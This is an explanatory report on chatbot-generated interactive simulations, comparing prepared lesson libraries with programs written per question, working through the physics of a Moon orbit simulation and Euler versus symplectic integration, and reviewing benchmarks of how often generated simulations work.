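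Programs can still have bugs when the error rate is zero, and the researchers list occasional code errors among the system's limits. The rate probably counts only obvious failures, such as a page the browser couldn't display, and misses smaller ones, such as a button that does nothing on the third click. It also doesn't measure whether the physics is right. Independent tests of generated simulations check this more closely and find more faults.

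Google has replaced the model several times since then. In May 2026 it said that Gemini 3.5 Flash did better on difficult coding tests than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind the April launch, and produced richer interactive pages. Today's system is therefore likely to have lower error rates than the ones the researchers found in 2025.

### The wait that the raters skipped

The research system could take a minute or two to produce a page. A conventional text answer begins to appear within seconds, and the user can start reading while the model writes the rest, but a program usually can't run until its code is complete. The raters compared two finished results, whereas a user has to wait longer for a simulation than for text.

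*Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes the same delay in a system that rewrote shopping pages for people with disabilities. Rewriting a full page took one to five minutes, and a session used roughly 220,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The paper considers a wait of minutes a step backwards for someone who browses quickly with a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud.

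Research on text answers suggests that timing affects how people judge quality. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed votes on compar:IA, a service where people compare chatbots. Users rated a stored answer that appeared all at once lower than one that appeared gradually. Among the gradual answers, a longer wait did not detectably raise ratings. *Vibe Interventions* (2026), however, cites work by Tan and colleagues in which modest delays made answers seem better because people took the wait for deliberation, but the longest delay raised doubts about reliability.

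The 82.8% comes from ratings made without the wait, so users would not give the same ratings, but this evidence isn't enough to calculate how much to reduce the figure. The difference surely depends on the user's purpose. A minute is a long time for someone who wants to know how far away the Moon is, but very little for a student who will spend a quarter of an hour changing its orbit.

### Preference is not usefulness

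The raters said which result they preferred, but nobody tested what they had learned from it or whether they could do anything new afterwards.

A generated interface can save effort. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), reviewers carried out routine tasks, such as making bookings and changing reservations, either by exchanging text with an AI system or through an interface it generated. The text version took an average of 3.4 rounds of exchange, and the interface took 1.2. Filling in one form is easier than answering several questions in turn. But the study drew its 100 tasks from those where the generated interface had already worked for all four models tested, so it doesn't measure how often users would get a working interface. The results for routine tasks also may not apply to simulations that help users understand something, such as an orbit.

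*Vibe Interventions* is less encouraging. Its participants used apps meant to help them change their behaviour, some fixed and some that a model had generated for them. The generated apps did no better or worse than the fixed ones on any outcome. One explanation in the paper is that participants could request changes only through an open text box, so they had to work out for themselves what to ask for. Users of the Gemini app are in much the same position. A student who doesn't know that gravity determines the Moon's path has no particular reason to ask for a gravity slider.

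Appearance can also influence which simulation people prefer without affecting what they learn. One simulation of the Moon's orbit might have a detailed Earth, a starry background and a slightly wrong path, while another has plain circles and the right path. A rater comparing them for a minute would probably choose the better-looking one, and could notice the error only if they already knew the physics.

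## Prepared lessons and programs written for each question

A chatbot can add an interactive lesson to a conversation in two ways. It can show a lesson that someone built beforehand, if the user's question matches the lesson's topic, or its language model can write a new program for the question, as Gemini does.

Three chatbots introduced interactive lessons in spring 2026. On 10 March, OpenAI's ChatGPT added modules for a list of topics. Anthropic's Claude began building new visuals two days later, and Google's Gemini added simulations on 9 April. In October, OpenAI and Google each moved toward the other's approach. OpenAI let ChatGPT make interactive answers on any subject, and Google added Immersive Explorations, a library of topics chosen in advance, to the Gemini app.

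### Libraries made by people

Prepared simulations are much older than chatbots. PhET, which made the orbit simulation described above, began in 2002. It offers well over a hundred free simulations, mostly for school and university science and mathematics. Its designers watch students use drafts and revise whatever confuses them, so each simulation takes a long time to make.

The Wolfram Demonstrations Project is far larger, with more than 13,000 items. Wolfram Research, which makes the mathematical software Mathematica, opened it in 2007. Anyone can contribute a demonstration, usually a short program with a few sliders, and the company's staff review it before publication. Visitors can download the code and change it.

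Students can't ask either library a question. They have to know that the library exists, search for the right item and work out how it relates to their problem. A chatbot with prepared modules spares them this work by finding the item and explaining it in the same reply.

### ChatGPT's list and what OpenAI added to it

OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026) announced modules for more than 70 topics, available to anyone with an account on any plan. When a user asks about one of these topics, ChatGPT can explain it and show a module where the user changes the variables and sees the formula and graph change. In the module on Pythagoras' theorem, for example, the user changes the sides of a right-angled triangle and sees the length of the longest side update.

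OpenAI named 25 of the topics, including Ohm's law, compound interest, the volume of a cone and the lens equation. Nearly all can be written as one short equation, which makes them easy to prepare because a programmer can check the module against the equation. The 25 don't include an orbit, an ant colony or anything else with many parts that affect one another over time.

OpenAI did not explain how it made the modules, but the fixed list strongly suggests that staff prepared them in advance, perhaps with a model's help, and that ChatGPT chooses the module and writes the text around it.

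On 7 October 2026 OpenAI introduced a broader feature, Intelligent UI, with its GPT-6 models. According to OpenAI's changelog, *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (2026), ChatGPT can now combine text, pictures and interactive elements, such as calculators, bill splitters and games, to suit the question. ChatGPT can choose the format itself and may still answer in plain text.

*OpenAI全面上线GPT-6并推出智能界面，聊天框变身应用生成器* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes an OpenAI demonstration in which ChatGPT drew a seven-speed bicycle in the chat. When the user clicked a part, ChatGPT highlighted it and explained what it did. The drawing is a labelled diagram, but it would be a simulation if the user could change the number of teeth on a gear and see how far the bicycle travelled for each turn of the pedals.

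Huxiu also reported that OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 to judge when an answer needs a visual layout. OpenAI has not made clear whether the model writes a whole program each time or assembles ready-made parts, such as charts and buttons. Its notes from October and November also don't mention what happened to the March modules, which may still appear for their topics.

The rollout began with paying users and reached the free plan a day later. Free users get GPT-6 Luna, while most subscribers get the stronger GPT-6 Sol. Pro reasoning, the most powerful option in the chat, doesn't support Intelligent UI, so people who pay for it have to switch to a less powerful setting to get an interactive answer.

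### Claude's temporary visuals

Anthropic has documented its method more clearly than OpenAI or Google. Its help page *Custom visuals in chat and Cowork* explains that Claude builds each visual "from scratch" in HTML to fit the user's question. Users don't need to turn anything on. Claude decides when a visual would help, and users can also ask for one.

Anthropic's announcement, *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* (2026), traces the feature to Imagine with Claude, an experiment from autumn 2025. Anthropic described that experiment as building visuals "without any code", which must mean that the user doesn't handle any, since HTML is code. The announcement's examples include a periodic table with clickable elements and a curve showing how compound interest works. Compound interest is also on ChatGPT's list of prepared topics.

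The visuals are temporary and may change or disappear as the conversation goes on. Anthropic contrasts them with artifacts, the documents and small programs that Claude makes for people to keep and share. A user can keep a visual by downloading it or turning it into an artifact. Clicking inside a visual can send Claude a follow-up question.

Around September 2026 the feature was still in beta and available on every plan, but only on the web and in the desktop app. Visuals made there did not appear in Claude's phone apps. Anthropic warned that quality would vary and recommended Opus, one of its stronger models, for anything complex.

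### Gemini's diagrams and simulations

Google had an interactive study feature before any of these. In 2025 Gemini began making diagrams for biology, physics, chemistry and mathematics. According to Neowin, students could click part of a diagram for a detailed explanation and related topics. A daily.dev summary of a TechCrunch article dates the diagrams to November and calls them similar to ChatGPT's modules.

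The similarity is limited. Clicking on part of a cell diagram brings up more text about that part, while moving a slider in ChatGPT's Ohm's law module changes the current. A student using the diagram learns what the parts are called and what they do, but can't test what happens if one changes.

The April 2026 simulations added that ability. Google says Gemini generates them, and people have obtained simulations on so many subjects that they are very unlikely to come from a hidden library. The details of how Gemini writes them are still inferred from Google's research system.

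| Feature | What starts it | What the company has disclosed about the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT modules, March 2026 | A question on a listed topic | Some of the topics, but not how it made the modules |
| Claude visuals, March 2026 | Claude's own choice, or a request | Claude writes each one from scratch in HTML |
| Gemini simulations, April 2026 | A request such as "show me" | Gemini generates them, with no further detail |
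| ChatGPT Intelligent UI, October 2026 | ChatGPT's own choice | OpenAI trained the model to choose a layout, with little on how it builds one |

### The argument for a new program each time

The case for having a model write each program afresh rests on three premises:

1. People's questions are too varied for any library to cover.
2. A model can write an adequate program for most of them.
3. A program written for one person's question serves that person better than a general one.

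If all three claims are true, a chatbot should write a new program whenever an interactive answer would help. Each claim faces a serious objection, and the objections are stronger for some questions than for others.

### How much a library can cover

Some questions are clearly outside the scope of any library. Anthropic's *Custom visuals*, a gallery of uses for the feature, includes an example for a charity planning a fundraising campaign. The user types a target, and Claude draws a pyramid with the largest gift at the top and smaller ones below. Each level shows how many gifts the campaign needs and how many possible donors it would have to approach. Dragging the target redraws the pyramid. The makers of a library for schools would have no reason to include this, and nobody can prepare in advance a chart of figures that a user has just uploaded.

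Schools in many countries teach the same few hundred topics in mathematics and science, and a large share of students' questions are probably about them. OpenAI reports that 140 million people a week use ChatGPT for help with mathematics and science. If many of them want to understand Ohm's law, it makes little sense for a language model to write a new program for each of them.

One reply is that a module can cover a topic without answering every question people ask about it. For example, OpenAI's list includes the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. A student might ask why the law fails at very high pressure. The question matches the module's topic, but a module that calculates everything from the law can't show it failing. To show why it fails, a program has to compare the ideal gas with a more realistic one, whose molecules take up space and attract each other.

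A larger library helps only up to a point. The Wolfram project has about 185 times as many items as ChatGPT's first list had topics, but many of them are variations on the same subject. The chatbot also has more trouble picking the right item from several similar ones as a library grows.

OpenAI's choices partly support the premise. In March it promised to add subjects to its list, and seven months later it released a feature without a list. However, it may have done so more to offer calculators and games than to improve lessons. It also has not published the share of questions that matched a module, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the demand 70 topics would cover.

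### Checking once or checking every time

Tests of generated simulations have found failure rates that vary widely with the model and the task. Even a low failure rate is a problem, because each new program needs its own check, while a person can check a prepared module once for everyone who will use it.

If a physics teacher spends ten hours testing a prepared lesson that a million students use, the cost per student is negligible. A generated program may have only one user, so no company will pay a teacher to spend even ten minutes testing it. The user has to check it instead, but someone who asked because they didn't understand the subject is poorly equipped to notice a mistake.

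Errors are also easier to correct in a library. When a teacher reports a fault in a PhET simulation, the project can repair it for everyone, or at least warn people, as Rouinfar's guide does about the playback setting that alters some orbits. Gemini may fix a fault that a student finds in a generated program, but only in that student's copy, and the next student could get a program with the same fault.

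The charity's pyramid shows how a wrong assumption can go unnoticed. The program calculates how many donors to approach from an assumed fraction who will give. Ten gifts require 30 prospects if that fraction is one in three, but 50 if it is one in five. Both versions would redraw smoothly when the user dragged the target. An experienced fundraiser might question the figure, but a volunteer running a first campaign probably wouldn't.

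Defenders of generated programs can answer that prepared modules haven't necessarily been checked. OpenAI has not described how it tested its modules, and a mistake in one would mislead everyone who used it. Prepared libraries can also become outdated, as happened when browsers stopped running Java and Flash. PhET had written many of its early simulations in them and had to rebuild those simulations one at a time. A generated simulation uses whatever the browser supports now, and when a company replaces its model with a better one, programs on every subject improve at once.

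That improvement doesn't reach everyone equally, because the quality of a generated program depends on the model, and free users of ChatGPT and Gemini now get weaker models than subscribers. OpenAI offered its March modules on all plans, so free users got the same lesson on Ohm's law as subscribers, which makes a prepared module the fairer choice where one exists.

### The same question, different lessons

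Writing a program for each question is attractive because the program can be tailored to the person asking. A student who asks about compound interest to understand a car loan can get a program that uses that loan's figures, then ask for monthly results instead of yearly ones. Google's raters preferred generated pages to ordinary text answers, but they didn't compare them with a good prepared simulation, so their preference doesn't show that tailoring was the reason.

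The drawback is that two students who ask the same thing may get different lessons. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different code. The earlier conversation and anything the chatbot remembers about the user can also change the result. For example, Anthropic suggests telling Claude to make all visualizations pink, which it will then remember. The colour is harmless, but a remembered preference for simple explanations could lead a chatbot to leave out a slider.

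Google's *Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* describes a prototype, separate from the Gemini app's simulations, in which a model generates each screen of an imitation computer as the user clicks. The interface is designed to vary. The model receives a record of the user's recent actions, so a calculator may look different to someone who has just visited a shopping cart than to someone who has been booking a trip. The developers can balance relevance against variation in the interface by changing the length of that record.

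Differences like these can affect the answer as well as the appearance. If someone invests $1,000 at 5% a year for ten years, and the program adds interest once a year, the result is

1,000 × 1.05^10 ≈ $1,629.

If another program divides the same rate by 12 and adds interest every month, the result is

1,000 × (1 + 0.05/12)^120 ≈ $1,647.

Both calculations are correct for their own assumption. But two students who compare answers will think one of them has made a mistake, and they can't find out why they disagree unless the programs show how often they add interest. A teacher faces a similar problem when they ask a class to double the Sun's mass and half the students' programs have no control for it.

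The teacher can avoid this by generating one program, testing it and giving everyone the same copy. Claude users can download a visual as an HTML file or publish it as an artifact. Sharing the chat is less reliable, because recipients have to log in and can't see the visual in the phone apps. ChatGPT has a shared workspace called Space, which OpenAI suggests using to make a study guide with a 3D model to explore. But people on the free plan can't open shared pages, and when Space reached Plus subscribers in November, it was only for those aged 18 or over, which rules out most school classes.

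Once a teacher has tested and saved a generated program, it is a prepared module. The model does the programming, which used to take the most work, and the teacher still has to check it. A single school could therefore build lessons that PhET would never have had time to make.

Variation between versions matters much less outside a classroom. A person learning alone doesn't need the same sliders as anyone else, and a second version may explain something the first didn't. Human tutors also teach the same topic differently to different people.

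### Combining the two

A chatbot doesn't have to choose one method for every question. The simplest combination is to show a checked module when one fits and write a new program when none does. Let q be the share of questions that fit a module, a the share of those for which the module gives a correct and useful lesson, and p the share of generated programs that do. If p is the same for all questions, the combined system succeeds in

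q × a + (1 − q) × p

of cases. Compared with generating everything, the gain is q × (a − p).

Suppose, using invented figures, that modules fit 40% of questions and work for 98% of those, while generated programs work 80% of the time. A library alone would then serve about 39% of all questions, generation alone 80%, and the two together about 87%. If generated programs worked 95% of the time, the library would add only 1.2 percentage points. The true gain is probably even smaller, because a library covers common topics, and models tend to write better programs for those because they have seen many examples.

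By this calculation, better models weaken the case for a library but don't remove it. Showing a module is still faster and cheaper than having a model write a program, and the module is the same for everyone. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot recognises when a module doesn't fit, which can be difficult, as with the question about gases at high pressure.

Another design keeps the program fixed and has the model supply the content. ChatGPT's flashcards, which OpenAI added in September, appear to work this way. The model writes questions and answers on any topic or from the student's notes, while flipping, marking and shuffling the cards presumably work the same for everyone. The buttons should therefore work, though the cards can still contain false statements. This design suits flashcards better than simulations because every set of cards follows the same rules, while an orbit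 and an electric circuit follow different ones.

The most promising design for simulations may be for the model to adapt a tested module. For a question about a moon of Jupiter, it could start from a tested orbit program, change the masses, distances and labels, and leave the gravity calculation alone. If the new values stay within the range that people have tested, most of the original testing still applies. If the student asks for air resistance, the model has to change the calculation, and a person or program has to test it again. The original module's tests would still help, because the orbit should match the original when air resistance is set to zero.

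OpenAI already offers the copying part of this for websites. Since October, people in a workspace have been able to ask ChatGPT to "remix" a colleague's published site, which creates a modified copy and leaves the original unchanged. The Wolfram project's downloadable programs would be natural starting points for remixing lessons in the same way.

None of the three companies has announced a lesson feature that adapts checked simulations in this way, so it is unknown how often the changes would break something. The design also depends on the model not changing the tested part. Google's research system rewrites the whole page after every change, so the model could alter the gravity calculation while changing a label. A safer version would keep that calculation in a separate file that the model can use but can't edit.

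## What makes a simulation correct: the Moon's orbit worked through

A correct simulation needs the right rule, a sound method for calculating its consequences, and a picture that doesn't mislead. A program can meet two of these requirements and fail the third. Google's example, the Moon's orbit, is simple enough to check against all three with a pocket calculator. The same tests work on any orbit program, and including them here doesn't imply that Gemini's programs fail them.

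### The rule for gravity

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the Earth's pull on the Moon weakens with the square of the distance between their centres, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. The pull accelerates the Moon towards the Earth at GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and r is the distance.

UCF Pressbooks' *Satellite Orbits and Energy*, a textbook chapter, derives the speed of a circular orbit from this law. Anything moving in a circle at speed v accelerates towards the centre by v²/r. Gravity has to supply exactly that amount, so GM/r² = v²/r, which gives

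v = √(GM/r).

At any distance, the escape speed is √2 times the circular orbital speed, or about 41% higher. NASA's *Moon Fact Sheet* (Williams, 2006) gives GM for the Earth as 398,600 km³/s² and the Moon's average distance as 384,400 km. At that distance, the circular speed is about 1.02 km/s and the escape speed is about 1.44 km/s. The Moon's actual average speed is 1.023 km/s.

The arithmetic is easier in units where GM and the starting distance both equal 1. The circular speed is then 1, the escape speed is about 1.414, and one unit of time is about 4.4 days.

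Two quantities stay constant along the whole path. One is the energy for each kilogram of the Moon,

E = v²/2 − GM/r.

The other is the distance multiplied by the sideways part of the speed (the angular momentum). *Project on the Kepler Problem (template)*, a university exercise, explains that the path is an ellipse if the energy is negative. If the energy is zero or positive, the Moon never comes back.

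Suppose the user launches the Moon sideways at 1.2. The energy is 1.2²/2 − 1 = −0.28. At the nearest and furthest points of an orbit the Moon is moving exactly sideways, so its speed there must be 1.2/r. Putting that speed into the energy formula gives

1.44/(2r²) − 1/r = −0.28.

This equation has two solutions. One is r = 1, the starting point, and the other is r ≈ 2.57, the furthest point. The same method works when gravity changes:

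| Gravity | Launch speed | Energy | Correct path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1.0 (1.02 km/s) | −0.50 | Circle |
| Normal | 1.2 (1.22 km/s) | −0.28 | Ellipse reaching 2.57 times the starting distance |
| Normal | 1.42 (1.45 km/s) | +0.008 | Escape |
| Double | 1.0 (1.02 km/s) | −1.50 | Ellipse dipping to 0.33 of the starting distance |

When a user doubles gravity, the Moon stays in orbit, though the user might expect it to crash into the Earth. It falls inward because a circular orbit now requires 1.41 times its original speed. But it speeds up as it falls, passes the Earth at about 128,000 km and climbs back to where it started. Each orbit takes about 11 days instead of 27.

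The Moon keeps returning at any launch speed below escape speed, unless it hits the Earth. Many combinations of the two slider settings therefore work, though Google's statement that the sliders show how the settings "create a stable orbit" could suggest that only one does.

It can be hard to tell on a screen whether the Moon has escaped. At 1.41 times the speed of a circular orbit, just below escape speed, it travels out to about 167 times its starting distance and takes 770 times as long as a circular orbit to return. At 1.42 times, it never returns. The two cases look the same once the Moon has left the screen, so a program needs to display the energy, or at least the distance, to show the difference.

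A circular orbit is also a poor test of the rule. Programs usually calculate the horizontal and vertical parts of the pull separately. *Basic Methods for ODEs*, a set of course notes on equations that describe change over time, correctly divides each coordinate by r³. If a programmer or a language model wrote r² by mistake, the pull would halve at twice the distance instead of falling to a quarter. The Moon would still move in a perfect circle at a launch speed of 1.0, because r stays at 1. But at a launch speed of 1.2 it would reach a distance of only 1.48, and no launch speed would let it escape.

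Many programs with the right law still simplify the problem by holding the Earth still, though the Earth and Moon both circle their common centre of mass. This error is small because the Earth is about 81 times heavier than the Moon, so that point lies inside the Earth. Leaving out the Sun matters more. According to NASA's *Moon Essentials*, the Sun constantly distorts the Moon's orbit, and the computer models that predict the Moon's position to within centimetres cover the whole solar system. A launch at 1.2 would take the Moon almost a million kilometres away, where the Sun would disturb it far more than it does now. These omissions are reasonable in a lesson about launch speed, but not in a program meant to predict next year's eclipses.

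### One time step, calculated two ways

A neat formula describes the shape of the Moon's orbit, but there is none for its position at each moment. *Few-Body Problems*, a chapter of a computational physics textbook, gives this as the reason for calculating orbits numerically. The program therefore works out a new position and velocity at each time step.

Blanes, Casas and Murua (2008), in *Splitting and composition methods in the numerical integration of differential equations*, describe two simple ways to take a step. Euler's method calculates the new position and the new velocity from the old values. The symplectic Euler method updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to move the Moon. ("Symplectic" is a term from geometry for a property that the true motion also has.)

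The Earth is at (0, 0) and the Moon starts at (1, 0), moving upwards at speed 1 in a circular orbit. The time step is 0.1, which is about ten hours for the real Moon. Gravity pulls the Moon to the left with strength 1, so Euler's method and the symplectic method both change its velocity from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1). Euler's method then moves the Moon straight up, using the old velocity, while the symplectic method uses the new velocity and moves it up and slightly to the left.

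| After one step | Euler's method | Symplectic Euler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Velocity | (−0.1, 1) | (−0.1, 1) |
| Position | (1, 0.1) | (0.99, 0.1) |
| Distance from the Earth | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| Energy (should be −0.5) | −0.4900 | −0.49999 |

The positions differ by a hundredth of the orbit's radius, perhaps a pixel or two on a phone, but the energy error is about 770 times larger with Euler's method.

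Euler's method moves the Moon in a straight line tangent to its circular orbit, so the Moon always ends up slightly too far out. Gravity acts at right angles to the Moon's velocity, so it should change the Moon's direction but not its speed. The method also increases the speed slightly. The Moon is then too far away and too fast, and both errors add energy. This repeats at every step, so the orbit spirals outward. The symplectic method also makes the Moon slightly too fast, but it puts the Moon slightly too close to the Earth, so the two errors' effects on energy almost cancel.

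Smaller steps help Euler's method, though slowly. *Basic Methods for ODEs* uses it to follow the Earth round the Sun for one year from a circular orbit. The Earth should finish at distance 1:

| Steps in the year | Distance from the Sun at the end |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.19 |
| 20 | 3.63 |
| 40 | 2.58 |
| 80 | 1.88 |
| 160 | 1.46 |

Once the steps are small enough, halving their size halves the error. At that rate, the program would need about 8,000 steps a year to keep the error to 1%, and the Earth would still drift further out the next year.

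*Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry* (Gauckler, Hairer and Lubich, 2017) compares the methods on the Sun and outer planets over 200,000 days. With Euler's method, the planets spiralled outward and the energy error kept growing. With the symplectic method, the orbits looked right and the error stayed small, even with much longer time steps. According to the paper, the symplectic method almost exactly follows the true motion of a slightly different system. That system conserves its own energy, which is very close to the real system's, so the calculated energy can't drift far.

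The repair only requires exchanging two lines of code, as Wanner (2010) points out in *Kepler, Newton and numerical analysis*. (His version moves the planet first and then calculates the pull at its new position, which works equally well.) Newton drew the same construction in 1687 to prove that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. According to a lesson on CoCalc, a site for shared computing, the physicist Alan Cromer published an analysis of the method in 1981, after a high school student had found it by accident. Cromer concluded that such methods differ in how well they preserve a quantity like energy, not in how accurate they are at each point, in a passage quoted in *Understanding Cromer's Stable Solutions Using the Euler Approximation paper* (Slaton, 2025). Watching the first few seconds of a simulation therefore isn't enough to show that it's correct.

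The symplectic method makes errors too. Blanes and colleagues ran it for 500 orbits and found that the average energy error did not grow, but the position error grew steadily. The simulated Moon would stay close to the right path but gradually get ahead of or behind its correct position. The method also makes an elliptical orbit slowly turn. The real Moon's orbit turns too, because of the Sun, so a student could easily mistake the error for a real effect. In a program with only the Earth and Moon, each treated as a simple point or sphere, the ellipse should not turn.

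Its advantage also depends on a constant time step. Gauckler and colleagues warn that the benefits disappear when a program keeps adjusting the step by the standard methods. A browser program could have a similar problem if it used the time since the last redraw as its step, because that interval varies. Browsers usually stop redrawing a page when the user switches to another tab, so the first step after the user returns might be minutes long and throw the Moon out of its orbit.

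### When a picture out of scale misleads

The Moon is about thirty Earth diameters away, according to *Modeling the Earth-Moon System*, a Chandra X-ray Observatory resource for teachers. It is about a quarter as wide as the Earth. If a phone showed the whole orbit to scale, seven centimetres wide, the Earth would be just over a millimetre across and the Moon a third of a millimetre, so almost any program has to draw them larger.

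The teacher's guide to PhET's *Gravity and Orbits* explains that the main screen shows the bodies larger and closer together than they are, to make them easier for students to work with. A separate screen shows masses and distances accurately.

Drawing the bodies larger than scale does no harm in a lesson about launch speed, because the pull depends on the distance between their centres, not their drawn size. It can cause false collisions, though, if the program also uses the drawn sizes to detect them. Suppose the program draws the Earth with a radius three-tenths of the Moon's starting distance, and the Moon in proportion. When the user doubles gravity, the two discs touch before the Moon reaches its nearest point, at 0.33 of the starting distance, and the program reports a crash. At that nearest point, the real surfaces would be about 120,000 km apart.

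Scale also matters for eclipses. The Moon's orbit tilts by about five degrees, so at its real distance the Moon can pass more than two and a half Earth diameters above or below the line from the Sun through the Earth. It therefore misses the Earth's shadow in most months. If a program keeps the tilt but draws the Moon only three Earth diameters away, the Moon is never more than about a quarter of an Earth diameter above or below that line and seems to pass through the shadow every month.

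An accurate picture of the Moon's orbit looks like a circle with the Earth slightly to one side, though many diagrams show an obvious oval. According to NASA, if the orbit were drawn to fill a sheet of paper, it would differ from a circle by less than the width of a pencil point. The Moon's distance from the Earth still varies between about 363,000 and 406,000 km in a typical month, because the Earth is not at the centre.

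Generated programs may well make the Moon too large and too close to Earth. *Diagrammatic Representational Constraints of Spatial Scale in Earth–Moon System Astronomy Instruction* (Taylor and Grundstrom, 2011) found that images in school textbooks and on educational websites commonly had these errors, as did students' estimates. Language models learn partly from web pages, so their training data probably includes many more inaccurate depictions of the Moon's size and distance than accurate ones.

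A program should at least offer a label such as "not to scale", but that may not be enough. Keppens (2025) writes that high schools hardly teach astronomical scale, and an article in APS Physics, a magazine of the American Physical Society, suggests that facts alone may not correct misconceptions about it. A button that switches to a true-scale view, like PhET's second screen, would probably teach more.

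### Double slits, double pendulums and DNA

Other subjects need different tests. In the double-slit experiment, light from the two openings travels slightly different distances to each point on the screen. Where the difference is a whole number of wavelengths, the waves reinforce each other and make a bright stripe. If the screen is far away compared with the gap between the slits, the distance between neighbouring bright stripes near the centre is

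λL/d,

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance to the screen and d is the distance between the slits. Green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres, slits 0.1 mm apart and a screen one metre away give stripes 5 mm apart. Halving the slit separation should double that to 10 mm.

The formula doesn't include wave speed, so the stripes should stay put when a user of the demonstration Neowin described changes the speed but not the wavelength. However, speed equals frequency times wavelength, so if a program holds the frequency fixed instead, a higher speed means a longer wavelength, and the stripes should spread out. The user has to know which quantity the program keeps constant before calling the result wrong.

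A double pendulum, which Chrome Unboxed used as an example when the feature launched, is harder to test. When it swings widely, its motion is so sensitive to small differences that even rounding errors eventually change its path. Two correct programs will therefore give different positions after a while, so comparing their paths point by point can't show whether either program is wrong.

Energy is a better test. Without friction, the energy of motion plus the energy of height should stay constant. So if the two weights are equal and start at rest, one may swing higher than it began, but their average height can never exceed its starting value. Users can see this without any figures. A program that used Euler's method with too long a time step would eventually break this rule.

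Constant energy doesn't prove that the forces are right, but small swings can help check them because they are regular. For example, a double pendulum might have two equal weights on light rods, each one metre long. If the user releases the upper rod at 5° from vertical and the lower rod at about 7.1° on the same side, the rods should swing in step and return to their starting positions about every 2.6 seconds.

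The DNA model doesn't move, so its shape is the only thing to check. Ordinary DNA is a right-handed helix, so when the molecule is upright, the parts of the strands nearest the viewer should rise from lower left to upper right. Turning the model round or upside down doesn't change this. A single wrong minus sign in the code would produce the mirror image, which looks just as convincing. A left-handed form of DNA exists, but it is unusual, and a program that shows it should label it.

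The strands should also make one full turn about every 10.5 base pairs (the "rungs" of the ladder), which is easiest to check by counting 21 rungs over two turns. Ten rungs per turn is an acceptable simplification for most lessons, but four or five is too inaccurate to teach the structure.

### Checks that any user can make

None of these checks requires reading code, although some require another prompt to add a control or a display.

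- **Time one orbit.** With realistic settings, the Moon's path should close, look nearly circular and take about 27 days of simulated time. ComPADRE, a library of physics teaching materials, has students make the same check on the Earth's orbit round the Sun.
- **Make gravity four times as strong and double the launch speed.** The Moon should follow the same path in half the time. If the path changes, at least one slider doesn't do what its label says.
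- **Watch the speed on a long ellipse.** After a launch at 1.2 times the circular speed, the Moon should be moving at only about 39% of its launch speed when it is furthest away. If it moves at a steady pace all the way round, the program is probably just sliding it along a curve.
- **Let the program run for at least twenty orbits.** If nobody touches the controls and the orbit keeps growing, the calculation is at fault, even if the law of gravity is right.
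- **Ask Gemini to halve the time step.** If the path changes a lot, the original step was too long.
- **Ask for an energy display.** The program should calculate the figure from the current position and velocity. With a small, fixed time step it may wobble slightly, but it shouldn't keep rising or falling.
- **Try the same change in a simulation that people have already tested.** PhET's orbit program is one option. OpenStax, which publishes free textbooks, recommends another, in which the user fires an object from a mountain and raises its speed until it orbits the Earth and then escapes.

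## How often generated simulations work

Nobody appears to have published a success rate for the Gemini app's simulations. Researchers have tested Gemini models on similar programs, with results from 3.5% to 100%, largely because they count different things as success. A program can succeed at four levels:

| Level | How a Moon program could fail |
| --- | --- |
| The program starts | The chat shows an empty box |
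| Its controls respond | The gravity slider moves, but nothing else changes |
| Its controls do what they say | The gravity slider changes the playback speed |
| The science is right | Gravity halves at twice the distance, when it should fall to a quarter |

A computer can check cheaply whether a program starts. Checking the science is much harder, because someone has to know the right answer first.

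### Scripted actions and reference pictures

*InteractScience* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models by having them rebuild 150 items from the Wolfram Demonstrations Project, split equally among mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and computer science. For each item, the model received a plan that listed every control, its starting value and what it should affect, and had to return a single web page.

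Scripts then operated the controls in a browser. For a slider, a typical script checks that it is visible and has the right starting value, moves it, and checks that something on the page changes. It then moves the slider to the end of its range and checks for a change again. The program passes only if every check succeeds. The instructions for writing these tests require proof that "change occurred, not correctness". The tests therefore measure whether controls respond, and a gravity slider that only changed the Moon's colour could pass.

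Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the study, passed 35.3% of these tests, and only 11.2% of its programs passed every test. Other companies' models did slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the most tests (41.5%), and GPT-5 produced the most programs that passed every test (16.1%).

The programs were probably better than these figures suggest. Each test contains about five checks. If a program met each check 81% of the time, and failures were independent, it would pass all five only about 35% of the time. Some checks concern details that wouldn't matter to a chat user, such as the exact starting value in the plan. The tests are also sometimes wrong. The researchers watched a sample of tests run on Gemini's programs and judged that 87.5% of those tests behaved correctly.

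Sliders, which Google's Moon example uses, caused more trouble than simpler controls. The researchers rated a task's difficulty by its number of controls, but models passed more of the control tests on the "hard" tasks. Many of the controls in those tasks were checkboxes, while the "easy" tasks relied more on sliders, which need a minimum, a maximum and a step size.

In a separate set of tests, a script set the simulation's controls to match a reference image from Wolfram and took a screenshot. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the two images using a checklist. One item might be that a projectile launched at 45° reaches its highest point halfway along its path. These tests check whether the controls work as labeled and, to some extent, whether the science is right.

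Gemini's programs scored an average of 54.7 out of 100, and GPT-5's scored highest, at 57.0. These scores are not the percentage of programs that were correct. The scripts completed their actions on Gemini's programs 86.8% of the time, so most of the lost marks came from faults in the picture rather than from controls the scripts couldn't operate.

A generated simulation can look right even when it is wrong. One demonstration of a spring scored 82.7 out of 100 on an automatic measure of visual similarity, but the judge gave it 32 because the program had drawn the spring incorrectly.

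Chen and colleagues also inspected 30 of Gemini's programs by hand, and some had more than one kind of error:

- 18 had errors in their logic or science
- 14 had layout errors
- 10 had wrong numbers or parameters
- 6 failed to display properly or had another basic fault

The 18 programs are the most direct evidence here about scientific accuracy, though their category also includes ordinary programming mistakes. The sample is small, and the model dates from 2025.

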